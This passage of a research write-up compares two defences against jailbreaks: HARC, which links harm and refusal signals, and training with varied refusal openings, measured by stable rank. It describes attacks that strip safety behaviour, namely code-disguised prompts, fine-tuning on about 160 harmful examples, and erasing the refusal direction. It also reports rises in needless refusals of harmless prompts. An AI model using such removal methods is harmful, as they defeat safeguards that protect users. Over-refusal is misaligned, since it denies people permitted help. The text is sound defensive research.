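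The experiment doesn't show that linking the harm and refusal signals caused the improvement. The penalty has separate terms for harm and refusal, and no version of the experiment trained only one of them. A stronger refusal signal alone might have been enough.

Resistance to the coding disguise improved least, as the theory behind the method predicts. After training, activations for rewritten requests moved towards those for plain harmful requests, while activations for requests disguised as code stayed close to those for harmless ones. The original models hardly represented the harm in the disguised code requests, which left the training little to strengthen. But only these two attacks appear in both the internal and the behavioural comparisons, which is too few to establish a general relationship between the two measures.

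The side effects were greater in larger models. In Qwen2.5-72B, the average harm score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but refusals on another set of harmless prompts, CoCoNot, rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. In Llama-3.1-70B, the harm score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 and these refusals rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. The average capability score changed by less than 0.02 in both models.

The researchers didn't test attacks designed to defeat the method, and they took their attack prompts from published collections instead of rerunning each attack on the trained model. An attacker who can keep rewriting a prompt until it works might do much better than the results in the table. They did attack the weights. Further training on about 160 harmful examples removed the protection, and ordinary refusal training failed after a similar number.

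### Varied refusal openings

Labunets changed a different property of refusal, how far it is concentrated in a single direction. The idea starts from the first word of the refusals in the training data. For one example, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the final activation is

g = −w_r + Σᵥ pᵥwᵥ

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score the refusal's first token, and the sum is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If every refusal begins with "I", every gradient contains the same −w_r, so training tends to push all the activations in the same direction. Refusals with different first words push them in different directions.

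Labunets measured this concentration by the stable rank of a matrix whose rows are the activations on harmful requests minus the average activation on harmless ones. The matrix's singular values measure how far the rows extend along perpendicular directions, and the stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of (9 + 1 + 1) / 9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. Values of 2, 2 and 2 give 3 because the rows extend equally along all three directions.

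In the main experiment, Labunets fine-tuned five versions of OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The versions differed in how many different first tokens their training refusals began with (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16). Labunets stopped training each version when it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all five started from a similar refusal rate, and then erased the refusal direction. Versions trained with more first tokens had a higher stable rank and tended to lose fewer refusals when the direction was erased.

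When Labunets tracked two of the versions throughout training, the refusal rate fell by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. On 40 questions, that would be 22 fewer refusals compared with 15 fewer, a difference small enough to arise by chance. The trend across all five versions is more persuasive, but it comes from a single model with 1 billion parameters.

The experiment didn't test jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't show that varied openings protect against them. The attacker had to be able to change the model's activations and could erase only one direction. That direction came from the test questions, which favoured the attacker, but erasing several directions might still overcome the defence. Labunets left that attack for later work. The training taught the model to refuse harmless questions, but Labunets reported no results for needless refusals or capability.

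Stable rank also failed to explain why erasing the refusal direction removed far fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning than after the later stages of the model's original training, since stable rank was similar at every stage. Labunets cautions that stable rank measures how spread out a layer's activations are, and that it can be low or high whether or not the layer's refusal direction has much effect on behaviour.

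The two training methods may work against each other. *HARC* brought the harm and refusal directions closer together in the layers it trained, whereas training with varied openings spread refusal over more directions. HARC's developers think its protection was easy to remove by further training because the method changed so small a part of the activations. Neither study tested its models against the other's attacks, so it is unknown whether a model can become more resistant to jailbreak prompts without becoming easier to attack through its activations.
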